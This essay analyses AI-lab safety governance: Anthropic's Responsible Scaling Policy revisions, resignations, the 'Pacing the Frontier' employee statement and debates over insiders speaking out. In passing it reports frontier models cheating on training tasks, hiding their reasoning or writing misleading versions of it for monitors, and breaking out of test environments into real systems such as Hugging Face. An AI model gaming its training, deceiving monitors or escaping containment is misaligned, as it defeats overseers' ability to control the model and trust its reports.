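On 19 September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set conditions for training and releasing more capable models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or harm on that scale.

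Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic would test a model every time its "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power, grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the safeguards for the next level were not ready, the company would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

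The company also wrote that rivals' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous, because that reasoning could lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, for an extreme emergency such as a rogue state heading recklessly for a global catastrophe, and said it would then consult governments and explain itself publicly.

By Gamson's second test, a rule that could stop training was potentially a large advantage for people who wanted caution, because it would limit the company's main activity. None of OpenAI's promises to its Superalignment team had limited OpenAI in this way. But Anthropic had written the rule itself, and its board could change it.

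### Revisions and Mikhail Samin's objections

The board changed the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) several times. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance researchers Williams and Freund, points out that version 2, from October 2024, had a much wider exception in a footnote. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic said it would then press the American government to act. In March 2025 the company dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for level 3 so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with sophisticated access.

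Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. To meet the policy's level 3 standard, which it put into force that May, Anthropic built filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. Their adoption of such policies is some of the best evidence for Amodei's Race to the Top.

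Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, thought the revisions showed that nobody could hold the company's leaders to their word. In a late 2025 essay, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, he questioned the strength of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the company's directors. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Samin also accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation it should have welcomed, and of weakening its policy without telling anyone.

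Anyone can check part of that last charge. By 2025 Anthropic had replaced its promise to keep enough money for a pause with a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. The company's long published list of changes does not mention this one.

### Version 3

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new one. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company "didn't really feel" that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

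| | September 2023 | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise to pause** | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Pause training of any model that needs level 3 security until that security is ready | Delay "highly capable" models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its rivals have strong safeguards and it does not |
| **If rivals are less careful** | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards and must press the government to act | Anthropic follows its own, more modest plan |
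| **Safeguards for far more capable models** | Tests for each level defined before training at the level below | Partly defined | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines a "highly capable" model as one that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. If Anthropic were in a close race against a careless rival to build such a model, the situation safety advocates fear most, it would have no specific duty to wait. In April, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but it did not promise to.

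One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Another was that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Claude could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these tests did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and newer models are available before such trials finish. Some of the strongest security measures, meant to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, were not yet possible for any company. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth.

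According to Williams and Freund, another reason was that declaring a model had reached a threshold could trigger a very costly pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and to set public but non-binding safety goals. It must disclose in these reports when it thinks a model poses a significant risk, even if rivals' models are as risky. If it relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It also promised not to use agreements with staff to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly, which OpenAI had once done. These duties are real, but Anthropic could meet all of them without delaying the training of its next model.

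### Was the promise ever binding?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in a long post that drew many objections on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. He had hoped they would encourage agreement about the risks and eventually shape regulation. But he accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, and he held the company responsible for this.

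In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. They had contrasted it with vaguer promises and invited him to hold the company to it. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

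Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception in the footnote, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But they warned that a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and that admitting high risk in a published report would attract much less attention. They also argued that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

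Two independent researchers found Anthropic's reasons convincing, which counts against the charge that the company simply gave in to its own interests. But Anthropic had already considered its main reason in 2023, when it decided that careless rivals could not excuse dangerous models. By 2026 it was richer and closer to building such models, so a promise that had required it to give up relatively little was about to require it to give up a great deal. It may have learned that the original policy was unrealistic, but it reached this conclusion at that point, and the conclusion suited its business.

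### The resignations of Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards against misuse, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before version 3 appeared. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the company, "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He also said he hoped to study poetry.

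The letter gives little support to the many readers who took it as an accusation. Sharma praised his colleagues and did not name any decision he objected to, so it is unclear whether he had the coming policy change in mind. His remark about values would also fit most demanding jobs. Still, he described constant pressure on people who meant well, which is close to what Michels would have predicted.

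Jacob Coxon was much more direct when he resigned in September. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His work was therefore on building the models rather than on safety. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

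Coxon's job gave him little reason to exaggerate the importance of safety work, and he knew firsthand how the race affected the people building the models. He was less well placed to judge how much influence the safety teams had. His complaint is also an objection to the founding argument. If every lab believes it is the most responsible, each has a reason to race, and a company founded to reduce the danger adds one more competitor.

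Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic then agreed with much of what he had said, and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said in a personal capacity that developers had only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

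Neither Hubinger nor Marks sounds as if working at Anthropic has led him to play down the danger. Marks said that more senior employees were more concerned, the opposite of what Michels's theory would suggest. That may be because the early recruits, many of whom are now senior, were the most worried to begin with. But insiders can keep their beliefs and still contribute to the outcome they fear, as Marks acknowledged when he described why companies keep building. He and Hubinger presumably think they can do more good by staying. By publicly agreeing with Coxon, they told outsiders a good deal about the danger, but this did not by itself change what Anthropic trained next.

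Anthropic also benefits from employing safety advocates. Their candour makes the company look honest, and their presence reassures others who are worried about AI that it is a decent place to work. Their warnings can still be sincere, but outsiders should judge the company more by how it acts on them than by its willingness to let staff publish them.

### Fears about unreleased models

The worries that Hubinger and Marks expressed under their own names were apparently common. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard, if not impossible, to contain in tests. Some had found ways to cheat on their training tasks, and the most advanced had hidden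 their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several told Axios that they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, or that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

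An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The report does not show how many people at each company held these views, and most of its sources were anonymous. Worried staff may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. But the spokesperson didn't dispute the general picture and was right about internal use. A company that withholds a dangerous model from customers can still use it to build a more capable one. Keeping models internal would therefore be an easy concession for a lab, since it might protect the public from misuse without slowing the race.

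### What the delay was worth

Six days later Amodei, who had signed a July statement by AI staff calling for ways to slow development, gave details of the delay in an essay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as a sequel to one from September that had called for a slowdown. Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

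He also announced that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) discussed the essay on LessWrong, where one reader pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

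The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, tried to estimate how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median estimates.

| Step | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
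| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The six-week pretraining delay may have slowed AI progress by only a few days because Anthropic's staff could keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improvements when training began. The 14-day wait should slow progress more because it would apply to every new model. Each model helps researchers build the next, so the waits add up. These figures come from a forecast of future progress with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the estimate for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the world would gain only a couple of weeks.

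The estimate measures only time, though, and leaves out any gain in safety. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay could reduce the danger considerably. It could also hurt the company out of proportion to the two or three days gained, since customers might move to a rival with a newer model. The delay is therefore stronger evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make a sacrifice than the estimate implies, though it would do very little to slow AI development.

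The delay also differed from the restraint Anthropic had promised in 2023, which was to pause until it met a standard it had published in advance. In 2026 the company chose when to delay, for how long and what standard to apply. Outsiders might still be able to check some of this, because Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who are supposed to have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but it still slowed down in this case. It had also paused some tests in the summer, after its models broke out of a test environment and got into real computer systems, much as OpenAI's had.

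Lifland thinks far more is necessary. In his view, researchers need many years to make the risk very small, so governments should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he still believes careful companies can build it safely. Much of their disagreement is about how hard alignment is. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence gives Lifland some support on that question.

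Anthropic's founding argument makes a long delay especially difficult for the company. If its influence depends on being near the front, a delay long enough to matter to the world would also reduce the influence that justifies its existence. It can avoid this loss only if its rivals slow down too, which helps explain why Amodei wants legislation. His proposals would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, so his continued support once lawmakers start drafting a bill would be a better test of his sincerity than another short delay.

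### The stock market listing

Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Nolan reported in September that its valuation could approach $2 trillion, and by late November its shares were trading on Nasdaq. Once a company is listed, its share price changes daily, and executives and employees who own shares can see how much money a delay might cost them.

Critics had raised the question of money before the listing. In the LessWrong discussion of version 3, one participant was astonished that people could write so much about the policy without mentioning that a listing would make Dario Amodei a billionaire. Karnofsky also stood to gain, because he is married to Dario's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. These financial interests don't show that either man's reasoning was wrong, and Williams and Freund, who didn't have the same stake, found much of it convincing.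 But Kwak's work on regulators suggests that people in this position may, without noticing, find it easier to accept arguments that favour their employer.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That weakens the suspicion that they want to be rich, but it may not remove the financial pressure. Someone who plans to give her shares to charity, perhaps to groups that work on AI safety, has a generous reason to want the share price to rise, and could see a costly delay as taking money from the cause. The party officials Michels described reasoned similarly about their treasury.

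Shares make it more expensive for ordinary employees to leave or to argue for a long pause. Coxon gave up all of his to speak, but a colleague with a family and several years of unvested shares might not. A rising share price can discourage criticism without any threat, unlike OpenAI's old exit agreement, and a company can't withdraw it in response to an open letter.

The listing also gives safety staff some new protection. Public companies must disclose serious risks to investors, and for Anthropic these may include human extinction. Staff who believe the company has misled investors about safety can report it under federal whistleblower protections in securities law. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can also legally weigh its mission against shareholders' profits. They can accept a long and expensive delay, although shareholders who dislike it can sell their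 shares or vote for different directors.

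## The "Pacing the Frontier" statement and the dispute over speaking out

Hubinger and Marks stayed at Anthropic after saying publicly how dangerous they thought AI development had become. A year earlier, people worried about AI had argued over whether safety staff should speak so openly. In 2025 two writers, Ishual and Bagiński, urged lab employees who would prefer a worldwide halt to superhuman AI to say so publicly. They thought politicians, and even staff at rival labs, did not know how many insiders held this view.

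Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he would not call for a halt. He thought a ban was politically out of reach, and he did not think alignment was so hard that every current plan would fail. If he did call for a halt, he expected that either nobody would notice or he would annoy people whose help he needed. Senior managers might come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, which would make them harder to persuade on important decisions. Famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton had already given public warnings, so he doubted that a handful of employees would add much. He said he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees called for a shutdown.

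Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, accepted in reply that it might be hard to find 50 people. But he thought that even a dozen respected people at a single lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say. He cared most about what politicians were hearing. An employee who says that AI carries serious risks sounds like any careful engineer, but a politician learns something quite different if she says she wants governments to shut down every lab, including her own, and works there only because the others won't stop. Soares said that several elected officials had concluded from the lack of such statements that the labs did not really believe in the danger.

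They also disagreed about honesty. Nanda explained that employees of a large company usually need permission to give interviews, and can lose it if they embarrass the company. He tried to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he could say nothing useful. He thought audiences should assume that a company's employees are not telling them everything they think. He admitted that people who watched a recent interview of his might draw some wrong conclusions, but he thought this was an acceptable tradeoff.

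Soares thought the harm was far too great, because the labs point to their alignment research as a reason to let them continue. A researcher who talks hopefully about her methods without saying that she would rather everyone stopped gives the impression that she approves of the company's work when she doesn't. He wanted her to mention her real view in passing whenever she spoke in public. If the company forbade even that, he thought she should probably leave and say why.

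Speaking out seems to be harder at some labs than at others. In the same discussion, OpenAI's Leo Gao repeated his view that racing to build superintelligence was a very bad idea, and a colleague who opposed any pause defended his right to say so. An Anthropic employee who worked on making models more capable wrote that a halt lasting decades would be an improvement, and reported facing few consequences for saying such things at work. But a former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind remembered being afraid to speak out at OpenAI, even when losing the job would hardly have mattered. The most frightened people were unlikely to join a public discussion, so these accounts probably make speaking out look easier than it was.

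The Anthropic employee added that quitting would probably be right if enough people at rival labs felt the same way and were ready to act. This supports Ishual and Bagiński, since people waiting for one another can't act until somebody speaks.

Nanda's position is difficult for outsiders to judge because they cannot see most of the influence he wanted to protect. Michels would have predicted that an insider would find reasons to keep quiet. But Nanda asked readers to remember that he might disagree with them before they concluded that his job had corrupted him. His reasons were specific, and some, such as his doubts about a ban, would apply equally to someone who had never worked at a lab.

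### Should worried people work at a lab at all?

Some campaigners thought a worried person should never get into Nanda's position. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore (2025) told people who had joined a frontier lab to work on safety to quit. In 2016 she had favoured putting safety people into OpenAI, which was then small enough for them to shape its culture. After ChatGPT, the companies had a valuable product and were racing one another. She argued that one recruit could not change a company of a thousand people with duties to its investors, and that "the influence goes entirely the other way".

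Elmore complained mainly that people keep quiet, some because they have signed confidentiality agreements and others because they hope to work at a lab one day or have friends at one. The labs can therefore quieten people they have never employed. She expected that if every safety-minded employee left, almost nothing would change inside the companies, but the movement outside would be clearer and stronger.

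Joe Rogero reached the same conclusion. He argued that most safety work at labs either helps them build bigger models or excuses building them. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers gave researchers some control over its behaviour, but also made chatbots good enough to sell. Rogero also doubted that insiders would make good whistleblowers. Labs keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, and because a whistleblower can usually act only once, she may wait for indisputable proof, which may never come. He advised people to work for independent testing organisations or on policy.

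Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Elmore that her advice was overstated and probably harmful. He argued that people who have worked at a lab know more and that the public takes them more seriously. The attention that Jacob Coxon's resignation later received supports this. Cotton-Barratt also thought that people hoping for jobs in AI policy were under more pressure to watch their words than lab staff were. In his view, Elmore had shown at most that some worried people should stay away from the labs, which is compatible with others joining them. Another commenter, calebp, listed further reasons to join, including well-funded research and the chance to steer a company at a critical moment or alert a government.

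One reader wondered why the companies paid such high salaries if these employees were not really helping. Will Aldred answered that they might be helping the companies build AI that sells, without making the companies more cautious. A good salary therefore doesn't prove that an employee has influence, because the employer may value the work for reasons the employee does not share.

A commenter named Jason asked who would replace the people who left. Elmore thought it would make little difference. Far more people want safety jobs at labs than the labs can hire, so the next candidate may be nearly as good. If so, a safety researcher has little effect by joining or leaving. The argument is weaker for someone who has rare skills or the trust of senior managers, because a newcomer could not quickly fill that role.

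Jason also made the most practical suggestions. He pointed out that nearly everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everybody. A person who joins a lab anyway could plan how to check whether her views are drifting. She could live on much less than her salary, keep friends who have nothing to do with the company, and announce in advance what would make her leave. The announcement would give outsiders a record of what she wanted before the job could change her. Her savings would let her afford to leave, just as the printers' officers could afford to lose an election.

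### What the signers asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it, and society "may need the option to buy time". But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow them all down together.

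Their one request was that the American government support international work on technical and political tools with which the world could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not describe the tools. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts said the labs wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind every company at once, with a way to verify that each had slowed down.

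Before this request could slow the race, the American government would have to agree, other countries would have to join, somebody would have to build the tools, and governments would have to decide to use them. The signers asked only for the work to begin. They asked nothing of their own employers, who could fully support the statement and still start training a bigger model the next day. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

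Reuters reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative. OpenAI's Sam Altman also told reporters that "we helped participate in the language on that", according to Bloomberg reporting cited by SmarterX. He did not say which words OpenAI had suggested, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company weakened the text.

The companies had already asked for something similar. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The following week OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*). The July signers were therefore asking the government for something their managers already wanted, which made the statement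 closer to a joint appeal by staff and management than to a protest. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven, by contrast, had wanted their company to give up a contract it meant to keep.

### Who signed

A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's estimate of the share of staff who had signed by the first evening.

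| Employer | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff, according to LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| **OpenAI** | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| **Google DeepMind** | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

LinkedIn gives only a rough count of staff, and some of the Google signers may have worked outside DeepMind. Even so, Anthropic's employees were clearly the most willing to sign. Another 62 signers came from Meta. Mowshowitz noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

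An unusual number of senior people signed, including Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta's AI unit and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were not among the leading names on the website. Many well-known safety researchers signed, as did some recruiters and sales staff. The signatories also include Coxon and Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI later fired.

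Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said only that AI development might one day become so fast that the world would need to pace it, which did not commit the company to any specific action.

Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers hid their names, even though chief scientists had signed openly. Some may have valued their privacy or wanted to avoid abuse from strangers. But if some feared how their managers would react to such a mild request, they would have been very unlikely to openly sign a call for a shutdown.

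In 2025 Nanda doubted that 50 people would speak out to demand that everything be shut down. More than 1,300 people signed the July statement, but it made no such demand, so this does not prove him wrong. Nanda signed it himself, saying that having the option to change pace was "obviously good". The signatures show that a great many employees will ask for preparations to slow down, but not how many would ask their own lab to stop.

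### One sentence with many meanings

Signers could add personal comments, and 70 of them had done so by the end of the first day. They wanted remarkably different things.

- Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".
- David Clyde, who works on training at OpenAI, was afraid of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.
- Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
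- Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down.
- Grace Atwood, also at Anthropic, did not want research to go any slower. She wanted companies to move more of their effort into safety.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, later said that he and most of the signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes both Ball and another signer, Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 percent, though he called this a very approximate guess.

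Mowshowitz, who admired the statement, explained how its wording made it easier to sign. It called for preparations to act, which a person can support without thinking that the time to act has come. It used the verb "pace" instead of "pause" or "stop", and it left out explicit mention of extinction, so signers didn't have to agree on how bad things might get. He thought it said about as much as it could without losing important signers.

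Soares called the statement "softpedaling". He noted that some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at between 2 and 20 percent and others at more than 90 percent, yet the signers began by saying that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He also thought the phrase "emerging risks" would mislead politicians, who would take it to mean models that break out of their test environments, when many signers were thinking of machines that could replace humanity.

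Soares suggested asking for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred this version but thought many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He is probably right, given what Ball and Hadfield wrote, although nobody tried the stronger wording.

Post-growth officials took the same risk when they chose agreeable words such as "wellbeing", but the comments partly protected the July signers from it. Readers can look up what Gao or Carroll was asking for, whereas an official who hides her doubts about growth leaves no such record. Axios quoted Gao's comparison of the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. However, only about 6 percent of the signers had left a comment on the first day, so employers can still interpret most of the signatures however it suits them.

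In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, Robert O'Callahan (2026) responded to a different criticism, that the signers were advertising their companies' products or wanted rules that would keep out competitors. O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, wrote that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that he believed every signer he knew was sincere. There is little reason to doubt him, but a company can also gain from sincere employees, perhaps more than from insincere ones, because the public finds them convincing.

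### A letter with specific limits

A letter from earlier in 2026 made a more precise demand. In February the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for surveillance of American citizens and for autonomous weapons. The government threatened to force the company to comply under the Defense Production Act, and was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the uses Anthropic had refused.

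Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They opposed the use of their companies' AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026)). Ishual and Bagiński had reasoned similarly.

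By 27 February, 176 people from Google and 47 from OpenAI had signed the February letter (Lee, 2026). Google had about 187,000 employees, so roughly one in a thousand had signed. The July statement attracted around five times as many signers within a day, but the two totals aren't strictly comparable because the February letter was open only to staff at two companies and people were still signing it. Anthropic's staff, who were the most willing to sign in July, had no need to ask for limits that their company was already defending.

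| | We Will Not Be Divided | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| **Who was to act** | The leaders of Google and OpenAI | The American government |
| **What they were to do** | Refuse two named uses | Support work on tools for a later slowdown |
| **When** | At once | No date |
| **Cost to the signers' employers** | Possibly a large customer | None until somebody uses the tools |

Outsiders can check whether a company has met the February demand by comparing its military contracts with the two limits, at least where the contracts are public. They have no similar test for the July demand. But the February signers were not challenging their employers' core aim either, since a lab can turn down one customer and keep building more capable models as fast as before. Their demand was precise but not especially ambitious, and an employee who wants her lab to slow down needs a demand that is both.

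### What happened next

The day after the statement appeared, Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. The American government does not appear to have begun the international effort the signers asked for. Nolan had described its AI policy that summer as chaotic and rapidly shifting. With few published rules, the government had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and had delayed the full release of an OpenAI model.

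A reader of Mowshowitz's first article had predicted disappointment. The reader argued that open letters work when employees pressure their own managers, as OpenAI's staff did when they demanded Altman's return. Physicists who signed letters against nuclear weapons, the reader noted, had little influence on governments, even though they had built the bomb. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, arguing that officials know they don't understand the subject, so a credible public warning helps them justify acting.

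Politicians used the warning, and some asked for much more than the signers had. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that they pause AI development. He quoted the signers' sentence about AI outrunning human control and reminded each company of its promise to stop if things became too dangerous. He said the signers had called for "a pause button", which was stronger than what they had written. Mowshowitz's second article reproduces the letter in full.

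In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked the labs on 3 September to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The labs would negotiate it together, and third parties could verify that they kept to it. The legislators had led the work on what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI. They did not want the framework to replace government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

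This request was harder for the labs to welcome because it required them to act at once. It still named no speed limit or penalty, so the labs could have satisfied it with a weak agreement. The headline on Gounardes' press release, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, was blunter than the text. John Schulman, one signer of the July statement and by then chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had wanted something similar. He had commented that he would like the labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

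The labs usually reply that they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all of them slowed down, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected this description in August. He argued that if a lab's own work is dangerous enough, continuing is a bad choice for that lab even if its rivals carry on, and that stopping would make it easier for others to stop. He thought nobody at a frontier lab should be doing research to make models more capable at that point. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded but had become less sure of his own view since the Hugging Face breach.

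Whether Irving is right depends on how large the danger is and who would suffer from it. A prisoner's dilemma is a fair description if a lab believes that it can train its next model safely and that only the wider race is dangerous. If the lab might lose control of that model, it has a selfish reason to wait. OpenAI seems to have accepted a limited version of this reasoning when it unilaterally stopped training after its models escaped.

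The companies continued to warn publicly about AI while building more capable models. In early September, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be sobering for everybody. A few days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July statement, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He argued that the risks of accelerating AI development were growing and that neither the industry nor governments were ready, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's delay in November was its own decision, not the result of the joint, verified framework the legislators had asked for.

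### A worked example with invented numbers

The July statement raises a question that the post-growth officials also faced, which is whether a mild demand with many supporters does more good than a bold one with few. An example with made-up numbers can show what the answer depends on. Suppose lab employees could organise one of three statements, each meant to delay dangerous AI work so that researchers have time to make it safer.

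| Request (all figures invented) | Signers | Added chance that it succeeds | Delay if it succeeds | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Develop tools for a later slowdown** | 1,200 | 12% | 5 months | 0.6 months |
| **Begin a verified slowdown this year** | 400 | 2% | 30 months | 0.6 months |
| **Stop now** | 40 | 0.1% | 100 months | 0.1 months |

The expected delay is the added chance of success multiplied by the length of the delay. As the demand gets stronger, fewer people sign and those in power resist it more, so the chance of success falls quickly. The first two statements have the same expected delay because the second would produce a delay six times as long but is only a sixth as likely to succeed. The call to stop has the lowest expected delay, even though it would produce the longest delay if it worked.

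The employers' gain changes this result. Suppose that lawmakers are also considering a binding law that would delay dangerous work by ten months. The labs endorse the mild statement, and this persuades some lawmakers that the companies are responsible and need less supervision. If the law's chance of passing falls by 9 percentage points, the expected delay from the law falls by 0.9 months, while the statement itself adds only 0.6. The net loss is 0.3 months, so the 1,200 signers would have done better not to sign.

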